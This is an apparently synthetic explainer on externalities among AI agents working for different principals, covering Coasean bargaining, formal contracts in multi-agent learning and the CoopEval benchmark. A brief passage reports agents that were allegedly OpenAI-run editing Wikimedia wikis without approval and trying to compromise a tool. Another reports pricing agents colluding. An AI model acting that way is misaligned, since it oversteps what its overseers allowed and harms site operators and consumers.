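# Externalities among AI agents, and how contracts, property rights and other formal institutions address them

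## What an externality is when AI agents act for different people

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone else's welfare that the decider has no incentive to take into account. In the standard example, a factory owner considers the price of coal but not the neighbours' coughs or dirty washing, so she burns more coal than she would if she bore all the harm from the smoke herself. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but harm gets most of the attention. Economics and law offer formal remedies such as contracts, property rights, liability and enforced public rules, which were developed for people and firms. AI agents now do some of the buying, negotiating and programming that people used to do, and researchers have begun to ask whether these remedies still work when software makes the decisions.

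An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, negotiating or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model plans again. The instructions can be very broad. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website, starting from $100,000.

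The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal. Computer scientists usually think of two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, while the law of agency also has rules for the third party who deals with the agent. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, calls a system "multi-principal" if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. A manager can tell two conflicting agents inside one company to stop, but if the agents belong to different companies, nobody can do this unless the principals have agreed on an arbiter.

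### A worked example

Suppose agents A and B work for different principals and both need data from a shared service, such as a free public database, that 1,000 ordinary users also need. A can query the service heavily, reroute its heavy querying so that it avoids interfering with B but interferes more with the ordinary users, or query lightly. The table gives each party's payoff from each option, in a common unit such as dollars a day, compared with A not using the service.

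| A's choice | A's principal | B's principal | 1,000 users together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 10 | −6 | −10 | −6 |
| Rerouted use | 9 | −1 | −12 | −4 |
| Light use | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

An agent that looks only at its own principal's column chooses heavy use, because 10 is more than 9 or 6, but light use is best overall. When use goes from light to heavy, A's principal gains 4 and everyone else loses 14 (5 for B's principal and 9 for the users).

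Light use causes 2 in harm, but its total is 4, compared with 0 if A stays away. The best outcome therefore includes a small externality, and a rule that allowed none would reduce the total by 4. The total column counts a dollar to A's principal the same as a dollar to a user. People can dispute this convention, particularly if the users are poor, but we need some such convention to compare outcomes overall.

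### Harm from agents that work as intended

Agent A has not malfunctioned. It did what its principal wanted, and a more capable agent would only have found the heavy option sooner.

A malfunctioning agent, by contrast, does something its own principal doesn't want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a purchasing agent that misreads a vendor's page and places forty bad orders before anyone checks. The principal has an obvious reason to fix this. But the error may also harm other people, such as workers whose safety depends on the item, and that harm is an externality. A principal who bears only part of the harm from an error will spend too little on preventing it.

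Disobedience is a different problem from an externality. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract, because nobody can spell everything out and so the designer cannot be sure what the agent is optimising. Disobedience and externality can occur in the same incident. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described one such incident in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It believes that agents operated by OpenAI edited its wikis without approval and tried, unsuccessfully, to compromise a public note-taking tool. It also attributes to them millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its query services in May. The tampering was misconduct, but the requests would be an externality even if the agents had been obedient, because they would have used the same server time if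 OpenAI had ordered them.

Open conflict is easier to distinguish from an externality. Someone who floods a server to bring it down takes the victim's loss into account, because they intend to cause it. In an externality, the loss is a by-product, and the agent's instructions need not mention the people who suffer it.

Making each agent behave well towards its own principal therefore doesn't solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that individually aligned agents, which each do what their designers and users intend, can still produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources. In the example, a single agent is enough to cause the problem.

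### When every agent has the same choice

Now suppose B can also choose between heavy and light use, with the same numbers, and the effects add up. If both agents use the service lightly, each principal gets 6 − 1 = 5. If only A uses it heavily, A's principal gets 10 − 1 = 9 and B's gets 6 − 6 = 0. If both use it heavily, each principal gets 10 − 6 = 4.

Heavy use gives each agent's principal a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so both agents choose it. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also a social dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Each principal gets 4 instead of 5, a loss of 1. The ordinary users, who had no move in the game, lose 18 because their burden rises from 2 to 20.

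Reid and colleagues give an everyday example in which an organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent spends freely because that helps with its own task, and the pool runs out well before the reset. They also cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

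*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tests a case where restraint should come more easily, because preserving the shared resource is compatible with each agent's own goal in the longer run. Four language-model agents each play a small electricity producer that has a surplus by day, needs power at night, and has to keep its own supply going. They share an energy reserve that refills under moderate use and degrades under heavy use. The paper calls the outcome "self-defeating over-appropriation", meaning that the agents drew too much even by the standard of their private goals. The overuse was therefore partly a failure of foresight or coordination, whereas a purer externality would persist even if the agents planned perfectly. Neither experiment instructed the agents to conserve, so both are evidence about what language models do by default, which is probably how many principals will run them.

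### Effects through prices

Suppose the owner of the shared service auctioned access instead of giving it away. A's heavy demand would push up the price B's principal pays, and A would have no reason to take that into account either. Economists call this a "pecuniary" externality because it works only through the price. They distinguish it from a "technological" externality, such as the server slowdown, in which one party's action directly affects another's welfare or profit.

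*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the traditional view that pecuniary externalities by themselves waste nothing. The owner receives whatever extra B's principal pays. People also buy slightly different amounts at the new price, but each of them had already bought up to the point where a little more or less made hardly any difference, so the loss from a small price change is negligible. The price rise may still be unfair, even though it doesn't shrink the total.

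Greenwald and Stiglitz then show how special this case is. In their model each household $h$ cares about what it buys and also about other things, $z_h$, which it takes as given: the level of pollution, say, or the average quality of the goods on sale. The profit $\pi_f$ of each firm $f$ can depend on such things too. Let the government introduce a small tax $t$, adjust incomes so that every household is exactly as well off as before, and check whether it has money left. If it has, the original equilibrium was inefficient, because the leftover money could make someone better off at nobody's expense. The gains and losses from the price changes cancel, since every unit sold is also a unit bought. Starting from no tax, the leftover revenue $R$ changes by

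$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\sum_f \frac{\partial \pi_f}{\partial z_f}\frac{dz_f}{dt}-\sum_h \frac{\partial E_h}{\partial z_h}\frac{dz_h}{dt},$$

where $E_h$ is the amount household $h$ must spend to stay as well off as before. No price appears on the right-hand side. Price changes matter for efficiency only if they move one of the $z$'s, but if they do, and the two sums don't happen to cancel, some small tax or subsidy can improve on the market.

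Imperfect information makes such $z$'s common. When only the seller knows a good's quality, buyers go by the average quality on the market. That average depends on which sellers the going price attracts, so anything that shifts the price also shifts the quality every buyer can expect. Incomplete markets, in which people cannot insure against every risk, have a similar effect. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that price effects reduce welfare in practically all economies. They prove that a welfare-improving tax almost always exists, but explicitly put aside whether a government would find and pass it. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, accepts that externalities are the rule but disputes the usual inference that only the state can deal with them. He prefers the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many of them privately if bargaining were cheap enough.

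AI agents can cause harmful price effects. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that shop for people whose preferences they know imperfectly. Prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out. But if many agents lean towards the same marketplace, they distort prices, even for buyers who never used an agent. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what agents buy and what people want lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

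Collusion is a clearer case. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without being told to, and Reid and colleagues note that the companies running them gain at consumers' expense. They cite German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models, but language models have colluded in simulations.

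### Who bears the harm

In the example, B's principal at least has its own agent on the service, which can notice the slowdown and perhaps do something about it. If A and B come to any arrangement, the 1,000 users are outsiders, affected by the agents' dealings but not a party to them, and formal arrangements easily leave such people out.

Harms also differ in how widely they are spread. Under heavy use, B's principal loses 6, which is enough to justify a complaint. The users together lose more than that, but each loses only 0.01, so hardly any of them would spend five minutes on it. A harm like theirs, spread over many people who each lose little, is diffuse. Krier gives a familiar example from housing, where a few homeowners gain noticeably from blocking a building while a large public that never organises faces higher rents and longer commutes.

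The two distinctions are independent. An outsider's loss can be concentrated, as when a defective part injures a worker. Diffuse harm can fall on the parties themselves, for instance if a service slows slightly for ten thousand principals whose agents use it.

### Shared resources that agents already use

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list open-source codebases, public databases and computing capacity among the "artificial commons" that agents share. All three have already come under strain.

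Public databases come closest to the invented example. Readers, editors and bots reach Wikipedia and its sister projects through the same access points, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers* (2026), so bots that overload the servers slow down everybody. The content is free to use, but the Foundation has to pay for the servers. In 2025 it reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50 per cent since 2024 and made up 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Much of this comes from crawlers that collect training data for AI models, which are simpler programs than agents but affect readers in the same way.

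The same crowding occurs with computing capacity on a commercial service. GitHub (2026), the largest host of software projects, began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was designing for thirtyfold. It said the main reason was the rapid growth of software development by agents. Monthly commits (recorded changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion about four months later, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, and a new traffic peak preceded an outage of more than seven hours. Agents may not be fully to blame for the outage. According to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, the company later concluded that a faulty setting had kept one component from scaling up, and that client programs had made matters worse by repeatedly resending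 failed requests.

In open-source software, the scarce resource is the attention of maintainers, often volunteers, who look after a project. An agent can write a proposed change, or "pull request", in minutes, but a person then has to read it. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four submissions was low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on large projects. These estimates come from people who are tired of the problem, and they count good AI-written code together with bad. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and maintainers rarely accepted them. Some flags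 were based on little more than a hunch that the code looked AI-written. The burden does not always grow. The curl project complained of a flood of worthless AI-written security reports in 2025, but by April 2026 it was getting a rising number of very good ones, nearly all written by people with AI help.

Agents can also hurt maintainers without sending them anything. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) observe that many maintainers earn their living from the attention of people who read the documentation and then hire them or buy a paid version. When an agent picks the software, nobody reads the documentation. The creator of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for web design, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, while use of the toolkit kept growing. If direct attention is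 the only way maintainers get paid, their model predicts that wider use of coding agents leaves less free software, of lower average quality, and makes people worse off on balance even though programming has become cheaper. If only professional developers use agents, and final users still deal with the software directly, the model predicts more and better free software.

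## Contracts: how agreed payments can remove an externality

In the shared-service example, A's heavy use costs B's principal 5 a day more than rerouted use would, while rerouting would cost A's principal only 1. B's principal could therefore offer A's principal 3 a day to reroute, and both would gain. Once that offer is open, A's principal gives up 3 a day if A continues its heavy use, so A has a reason to take the harm to B into account. A contract is an agreement of this kind, which all parties accept and which attaches payments or duties to their actions.

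The classic argument that people can settle externalities by private deals is in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960).

### The rancher and the farmer

Coase imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second destroys two more, the third three more and the fourth four more. A ton sells for $1.

If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer adds $3 to his bill, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If he owes nothing, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to reduce the herd from three steers to two. The rancher loses that money if he keeps the third steer, so it still has to earn more than $3 to be worth keeping. If it earns only $2.50, he gives it up under either rule, because keeping it would add $3 in damages under the first and the farmer can offer him,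 say, $2.75 under the second. The law determines who pays whom, and so who ends up richer, but the herd is the same size.

According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear, and bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, the use of resources doesn't depend on who holds the rights.

Coase also thought it a mistake to treat the rancher as the only cause of the harm. The damage requires both cattle and crops, and protecting the crops means less meat. In one of his examples, a farmer can grow crops worth $12 at a cost of $10, and the cattle would destroy $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, he can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land uncultivated, and both are better off than if the farmer plants and then collects damages. Here the cheapest way to avoid the harm is for the victim, the farmer, not to plant.

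In *AI at Your Side*, the economist Galiani retells another of Coase's examples, in which a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop the smoke for $90, but the neighbours could avoid the harm for $40. A $100 tax on the smoke makes the factory spend the $90, even though $40 would have been enough.

### What the argument needs

The two sides must know who holds the right. If the rancher believes he may let his cattle roam and the farmer believes he may not, each will wait for the other to pay. Coase says that without an initial assignment of rights, the market has nothing to transfer. Which side gets the right matters less, as long as bargaining costs nothing.

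Bargaining is never free, and Coase called the assumption that it is very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Galiani shows how these transaction costs change the result. In his example, a steer sells for $300, the first costs $100 to raise, each further one costs $50 more than the last, and every steer does $100 of damage. A rancher who ignores the damage keeps five. The efficient number is three, because once the damage is counted, the fourth steer loses $50 and the fifth loses $100. If a deal costs $200 to reach, a liable rancher still stops at three, since he owes the damages whether or not anyone negotiates. But if he isn't liable, the herd stays at five, because a deal to remove the last two steers would save only $150.

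So in practice the assignment of rights often determines how people use resources, which was Coase's main point. He never accepted the theorem as a summary of his contribution. According to Galiani, he later complained that people called the world of zero transaction costs "Coasian" when it was the world he wanted economists to leave.

The parties must also be able to rely on the deal. A rancher who takes the farmer's money in spring could quietly buy another steer in summer, and a farmer who expects this won't pay. Similarly, A could accept 3 a day to reroute its queries and then send the heavy ones from a second account. Galiani cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that deals that would give a country better institutions never happen because rulers can't bind themselves to keep their promises.

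Finally, Coase's examples have two parties, or very few. Smoke may affect so many people that bringing them all into a deal costs more than the deal would save. Galiani also cites a result by Aivazian and Callen (1981) that even costless bargaining can fail with three parties. Suppose three parties can gain 12 by cooperating, any two can gain 10 without the third, and one alone gains nothing. An equal split gives each 4, but two of them can leave and take 5 each. The one left out can then offer one of those two 6 to switch partners, and so on. To keep any pair from leaving, every pair must receive at least 10 between them, which requires a total of 15, but only 12 is available.

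Coase considered other arrangements for cases where bargaining costs too much. One is for a single company to own both the ranch and the farm, so that a manager counts both the meat and the crops and gives an order. Another is government regulation, which Coase thought could well do better when many people are affected, as with smoke. But he also thought economists overrated regulation, since officials make mistakes, face political pressure and apply general rules to cases they don't fit. Often, he added, it is best to do nothing, because every remedy would cost more than the harm. He said that only detailed study of actual cases could show which arrangement is best.

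AI could reduce some of these costs. Galiani points out that AI systems already draft contracts and monitor compliance. But he adds that lower transaction costs do not determine who owns which right, which must be settled before anyone can trade.

### The bargain between A and B

The table puts the shared-service numbers in the form that matters for a deal between A and B.

| A's choice | A's and B's principals together | 1,000 users together |
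|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 4 | −10 |
| Rerouted use | 8 | −12 |
| Light use | 5 | −1 |

A's principal needs at least 1 to accept rerouting, and B's principal will pay at most 5 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they share a gain of 4. The price depends on how well each side bargains.

If the rights are reversed, A may not disturb B without permission. Heavy use would earn A's principal 10, but A's principal would owe B's principal at least 6 for it, leaving at most 4. Rerouting earns 9 and does B only 1 of harm, which leaves 8, and light use leaves 5. A still reroutes, as Coase's argument predicts, but now A's principal pays and B's principal no longer bears a loss.

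It might also be better for B to change its behavior. If B could query at night at an extra cost of 0.5 a day, and A did not disturb it then, A could continue its heavy use and the two principals would have 9.5 between them instead of 8. With free bargaining, they would reach this solution too.

The possibility of payment gives A's principal a reason to threaten heavy use that it doesn't need. Coase noticed that the rancher might likewise enlarge his herd to extract a larger payment. He regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries that don't change the final size of the herd. They can still do damage while they last, though, and they cost an agent less than a rancher, because sending a million queries costs less than buying a steer.

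The contract improves the overall total from −6 to −4, still below the 4 that light use would bring. B's principal has no reason to pay for light use, because B loses 1 whether A's traffic is rerouted or A switches to light use. The users lose 2 more than they did before the deal. They would gain 11 if A went from rerouted to light use, and A's principal would want only 3 to make that change. That is about a third of a cent a day from each user, but someone would have to find the thousand users, get them to agree and collect the money.

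### A contract as a change to the game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) formalized the idea in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* for reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions and shift towards those that bring more reward. They use a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state $s$, every agent acts, and the state and the combined actions $a$ determine each agent's reward $R_i(s,a)$ and the probability of each next state.

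A contract is a rule $\theta$ that moves reward between the $n$ agents, depending on the state and on what they do:

$$R_i'(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i(s,a)=0.$$

Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract. If every other agent accepts, the contract binds them all. Otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers in the contract sum to zero, so the agents need no outside subsidy.

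The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, shows the effect. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

| No contract | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. A contract could require any player who defects to pay the other 1.5.

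| With the contract | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel. Cooperation is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and no money changes hands. Any payment above 1 would work. A payment of 0.5 would change nothing, because defecting would still be better by 0.5.

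The version of the shared-service game in which both agents choose between heavy and light use has the same structure. A principal gains 4 when its agent switches to heavy use, so a charge for heavy use of slightly more than 4, paid to the other principal, leads both agents to choose light use. This happens to be better for the ordinary users too.

### Why every equilibrium becomes efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of every fully observed Markov game is jointly optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. This condition rules out empty threats, such as threatening to veto a contract that the player would prefer to accept.

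Let $W^*$ be the agents' total payoff under the best joint plan, and let $v_j$ be what agent $j$ expects to earn if someone vetoes the contract and all the agents play the original game. Agent $j$ accepts any contract that gives it more than $v_j$ and vetoes any that gives it less.

The proposer, agent 1, can always write a contract that implements the best plan. The contract charges agents more for departing from the plan than any of them could gain by doing so, and it adds payments that leave each agent $j$ other than the proposer with $v_j$ plus a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The others accept, everyone follows the plan, and the proposer keeps the rest.

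Now suppose there were an equilibrium with a lower total, $W$. The others must be getting at least $v_j$ each, since otherwise they would have used their veto. So the proposer's payoff $u_1$ satisfies

$$u_1\;\le\; W-\sum_{j\neq 1}v_j\;<\;W^*-\sum_{j\neq 1}v_j-(n-1)\varepsilon$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The right-hand side is what the proposer would get by offering the contract just described, so it would do better to offer that one, and the supposed equilibrium was not an equilibrium. With three or more agents, the argument also needs each responder to vote as if its own vote decided the matter. If they vote simultaneously, all of them might reject a good contract merely because each expects somebody else to.

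The proof also shows who gets the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives a total of −4 and mutual cooperation −2, so there are 2 units to share. Player 1 can propose that player 2 pay it 1 when both cooperate, with large charges for defecting. Player 1 then gets 0 and player 2 gets −2, the same as player 2 would get without a contract. Player 2 can't hold out for more because the only alternative to accepting is the original game. The result is efficient, but few people would call it fair. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) tried to address this in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*. They let a fairness-minded principal set the contract terms, and found that it could learn to equalise the agents' outcomes in a social dilemma without losing efficiency.

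"Jointly optimal" refers only to the agents in the game. If A and B can each reroute as well as choose heavy or light use, their best contract has both of them reroute. Each principal then gets 8, compared with 5 under light use and 4 with no contract. The ordinary users, whose losses are not included in $W^*$, lose 24, compared with 20 with no contract.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on full observation. The charge for leaving the plan depends on the state and on everyone's actions, so A's payment for rerouting can depend on its queries only if the parties can see which queries are A's. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), a journal version of the paper, relaxes this assumption. It shows that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state,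 which is a weaker result than reaching the optimum.

The set of contracts must also include the one the proposer needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cap of 0.5 on payments would prevent any useful deal. Contracts between people can't spell out every situation in advance, so a set rich enough to always include the needed contract is an idealisation.

The theorem has a single proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the result fails with two. One possible cause is a failure to coordinate. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma write down a contract at the same time, and a contract takes effect only if the two versions match. Neither player can create a contract alone, so if each expects the other to write nothing, it is an equilibrium for both to write nothing and defect, as they would without contracts. The versions would also fail to match if each player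 wrote the one that gave them the whole gain. A single proposer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer avoids the problem, but somebody has to decide who gets that role, which is worth a lot.

In the model, transfers happen automatically once everyone has accepted the contract, and no agent can refuse to pay, run out of money or disguise what it did. Coase's costs of finding the parties, negotiating and inspecting are all zero. The agents must also have something they can transfer. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design and propose their own contracts, points out that transfers often don't work because people value things differently. For example, someone may be emotionally attached to an object that the recipient values less.

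So the theorem is best read as closely related to Coase's argument. It gives an exact procedure instead of assuming that the parties will bargain, and it proves that the procedure works, but it needs much the same conditions as Coase's argument.

### Experiments with learning agents

A theorem about equilibria doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find one, so Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents in simple one-move games and in three longer simulations, with 2, 4 and 8 agents. The agents were small networks trained from scratch on each game, and the work predates today's language-model agents.

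In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and an agent that cleans the river leaves the apples to the others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so if agents pick too many, a patch can stop growing back permanently. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a point where the road narrows. A delay is much worse for the ambulance than for a car, but the drivers in front have no reason to let it through.

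The researchers designed a simple family of contracts for each simulation and let the agents settle the payment amount. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents paid an agent for the waste it cleaned up. In Emergency Merge, the ambulance paid the cars that let it pass, much as the farmer pays the rancher in Coase's example.

They compared contracting with three alternatives: a single learner that controlled all the agents and maximised their total reward, agents that each learned selfishly without contracts, and agents that could give each other reward as gifts. The single learner gives an idea of what full central control can achieve, but it is an imperfect benchmark because it has to search an enormous number of combined actions when there are many agents.

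In straightforward training with contracts, an agent can't tell whether a contract is worth signing until it has learned how everybody behaves under it, but if it rejects contracts early on, it never learns this. The researchers addressed this problem with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The agents first learn how to act under many different contracts, whether or not they would have agreed to them, and only then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

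With MOCA, contracting generally earned the agents more in total than selfish learning or gifts did, but it did not reach the best possible total in every simulation. One likely reason is that a family of contracts with one adjustable amount is much more limited than the set in the theorem, and may not include a contract that makes the best plan worthwhile for everyone. Another is that the agents have to learn good behaviour under many contracts at once, while the other agents are still changing theirs. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) has since automated part of the search for contracts. Its method looks for contracts that are both workable and high-performing, and in social dilemmas it found ones that significantly improved coordination.

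These experiments are decent evidence that selfish learners respond to contractual payments roughly as the theory predicts, but weak evidence about how contracts would work outside simulations. People chose the contract terms to fit each problem, and the simulation enforced those terms perfectly.

### Gifts, promises and one-sided offers

A contract's payments depend on what the agents do, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. Weaker arrangements lack one of these features.

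A gift has no conditions attached, so a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who hands over 1.5 is 1.5 poorer, and the other player still gains 1 by defecting. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that such gifts don't change behaviour in the equilibria of one-shot games. They also find that gifts make learning agents more likely to settle on the good equilibrium in coordination games such as Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag together is already an equilibrium but is risky if the partner doesn't turn up. In a true social dilemma, the good outcome isn't an equilibrium, so gifts can't help players settle on it unless they meet repeatedly and can reward each other later.

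Agents can also bind themselves to actions instead of payments, as in earlier work by Hughes and colleagues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment "I will cooperate if you also sign" solves the problem without any money. Such commitments don't help A and B in the original example, where only A has a choice to make. B has no action to offer in exchange for rerouting, so A has no reason to sign unless B's principal can pay.

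A one-sided offer is a player's binding promise to pay another, which takes effect without the other's acceptance. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. These promises make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the players also choose which promises to make, and they may prefer different ones. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that binding offers don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even with complete information and free contracting. *CoopEval* adds that, by Jackson and Wilkie's results, one-sided offers fail to bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

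Geffner and colleagues use the game of Chicken to show how an offer can backfire. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2, the best total available. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve they get nothing, and if both go straight each loses 10. Player 1 now makes a binding promise to pay 20 to player 2 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

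This promise works as a threat, although it looks generous. Player 1 would now end up with −19 by swerving against a player who goes straight, which is worse than a crash, so player 1 will go straight whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can see this and swerves. Player 1 gets 2 and never pays the 20, and the promise has reduced the total from 3 to 2. If player 2 had expected to get 2 in the original game, it would have vetoed the deal.

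A veto also protects players against low offers. In another of their examples, two players choose between options I and II. If both choose I, they get nothing, and this is the only equilibrium. If both choose II, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3, and if their choices differ, each gets −2. The total is highest if both choose II, so player 1 should compensate player 2. With one-sided offers, player 1 has to pay only 1. That raises player 2's payoff to −2, the same as player 2 would get by switching to I alone, so both choosing II becomes an equilibrium. Player 2 is then worse off than without any offers, when the payoff was 0. If player 2 could veto the payments and return to the original game, player 1 would have to offer at least 3.

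Geffner and colleagues show that such a right to cancel restores efficiency, in the sense that the players can reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves each better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But they think this right is often unrealistic because it lets players void others' binding promises. They propose instead that players make promises in rounds. In each round, players can promise only up to a small cap, everyone sees the promises, and the next round takes place only if everyone agrees. In the example, player 1 promises 1 more in each of six rounds, after which both choose II and get 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the rounds stop and both go back to option I. The cap keeps any single promise too small to have the effect that the promise of 20 had in Chicken.

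This procedure reaches nearly all the results that the right to cancel would allow. But its guarantee is weaker than the one Christoffersen and colleagues prove for a single proposer. The step-by-step procedure has efficient equilibria, but it can also have inefficient ones, and the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

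## Whether language-model agents make contracts that work

Christoffersen and colleagues trained their agents by having them play each game many times, under types of contract that people had designed for that game. An agent built on a language model usually has not practised the game. It reads a description of the situation, and to use a contract, it has to write one and get the other agents to sign. *CoopEval* tests whether language models can do this, and compares contracts with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent.

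### Four games

The benchmark covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes six models in all. The instructions tell each model to maximise its own points. The models play four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
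- **Public Goods Game.** Three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who put nothing in.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Both would like to settle on 5, but naming 4 against a 5 earns 6, naming 3 against a 4 earns 5, and so on down to 2.
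- **Trust Game.** Player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, who decides whether to share the returns. If player 1 invests and player 2 shares, each gets 10. If player 1 invests and player 2 keeps everything, player 2 gets 20 and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 doesn't invest and player 2 doesn't share, each gets 4.

The researchers tried every combination of models three times. In the unmodified games, the models averaged only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Nearly all the models' choices were to defect, except those of GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games and lost points by doing so.

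### Four mechanisms

A mechanism here means a change to a game's rules that leaves every player free to act as before and adds no points from outside.

With *contracts*, each agent proposes a list that sets a payment for each action. A player who takes the action either receives that payment from the others or pays it to them. Each agent can approve any number of proposals, and the one with the most approvals takes effect only if everyone signs it.

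With *mediation*, a player can delegate its move to a third party, whose plan is public and depends on how many players have delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. So if one player has delegated, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting independently. The agents propose mediators and vote on them as they do with contracts.

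With *repetition*, the same players meet again. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, and players see what everyone did in the last three rounds. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 immediately, but loses 1 in every later round in which both defect instead of cooperating. On average there are four more rounds, so defecting lowers a player's expected total payoff if the partner retaliates for long enough.

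With *reputation*, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's record. In one version, the record covers only the partner's own games. A fuller version adds the records of the players that partner has met, which helps the player tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this requires further rounds to be likely enough, and reputation also needs the fuller record. In each proof, players do their part in the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and otherwise return to the original equilibrium.

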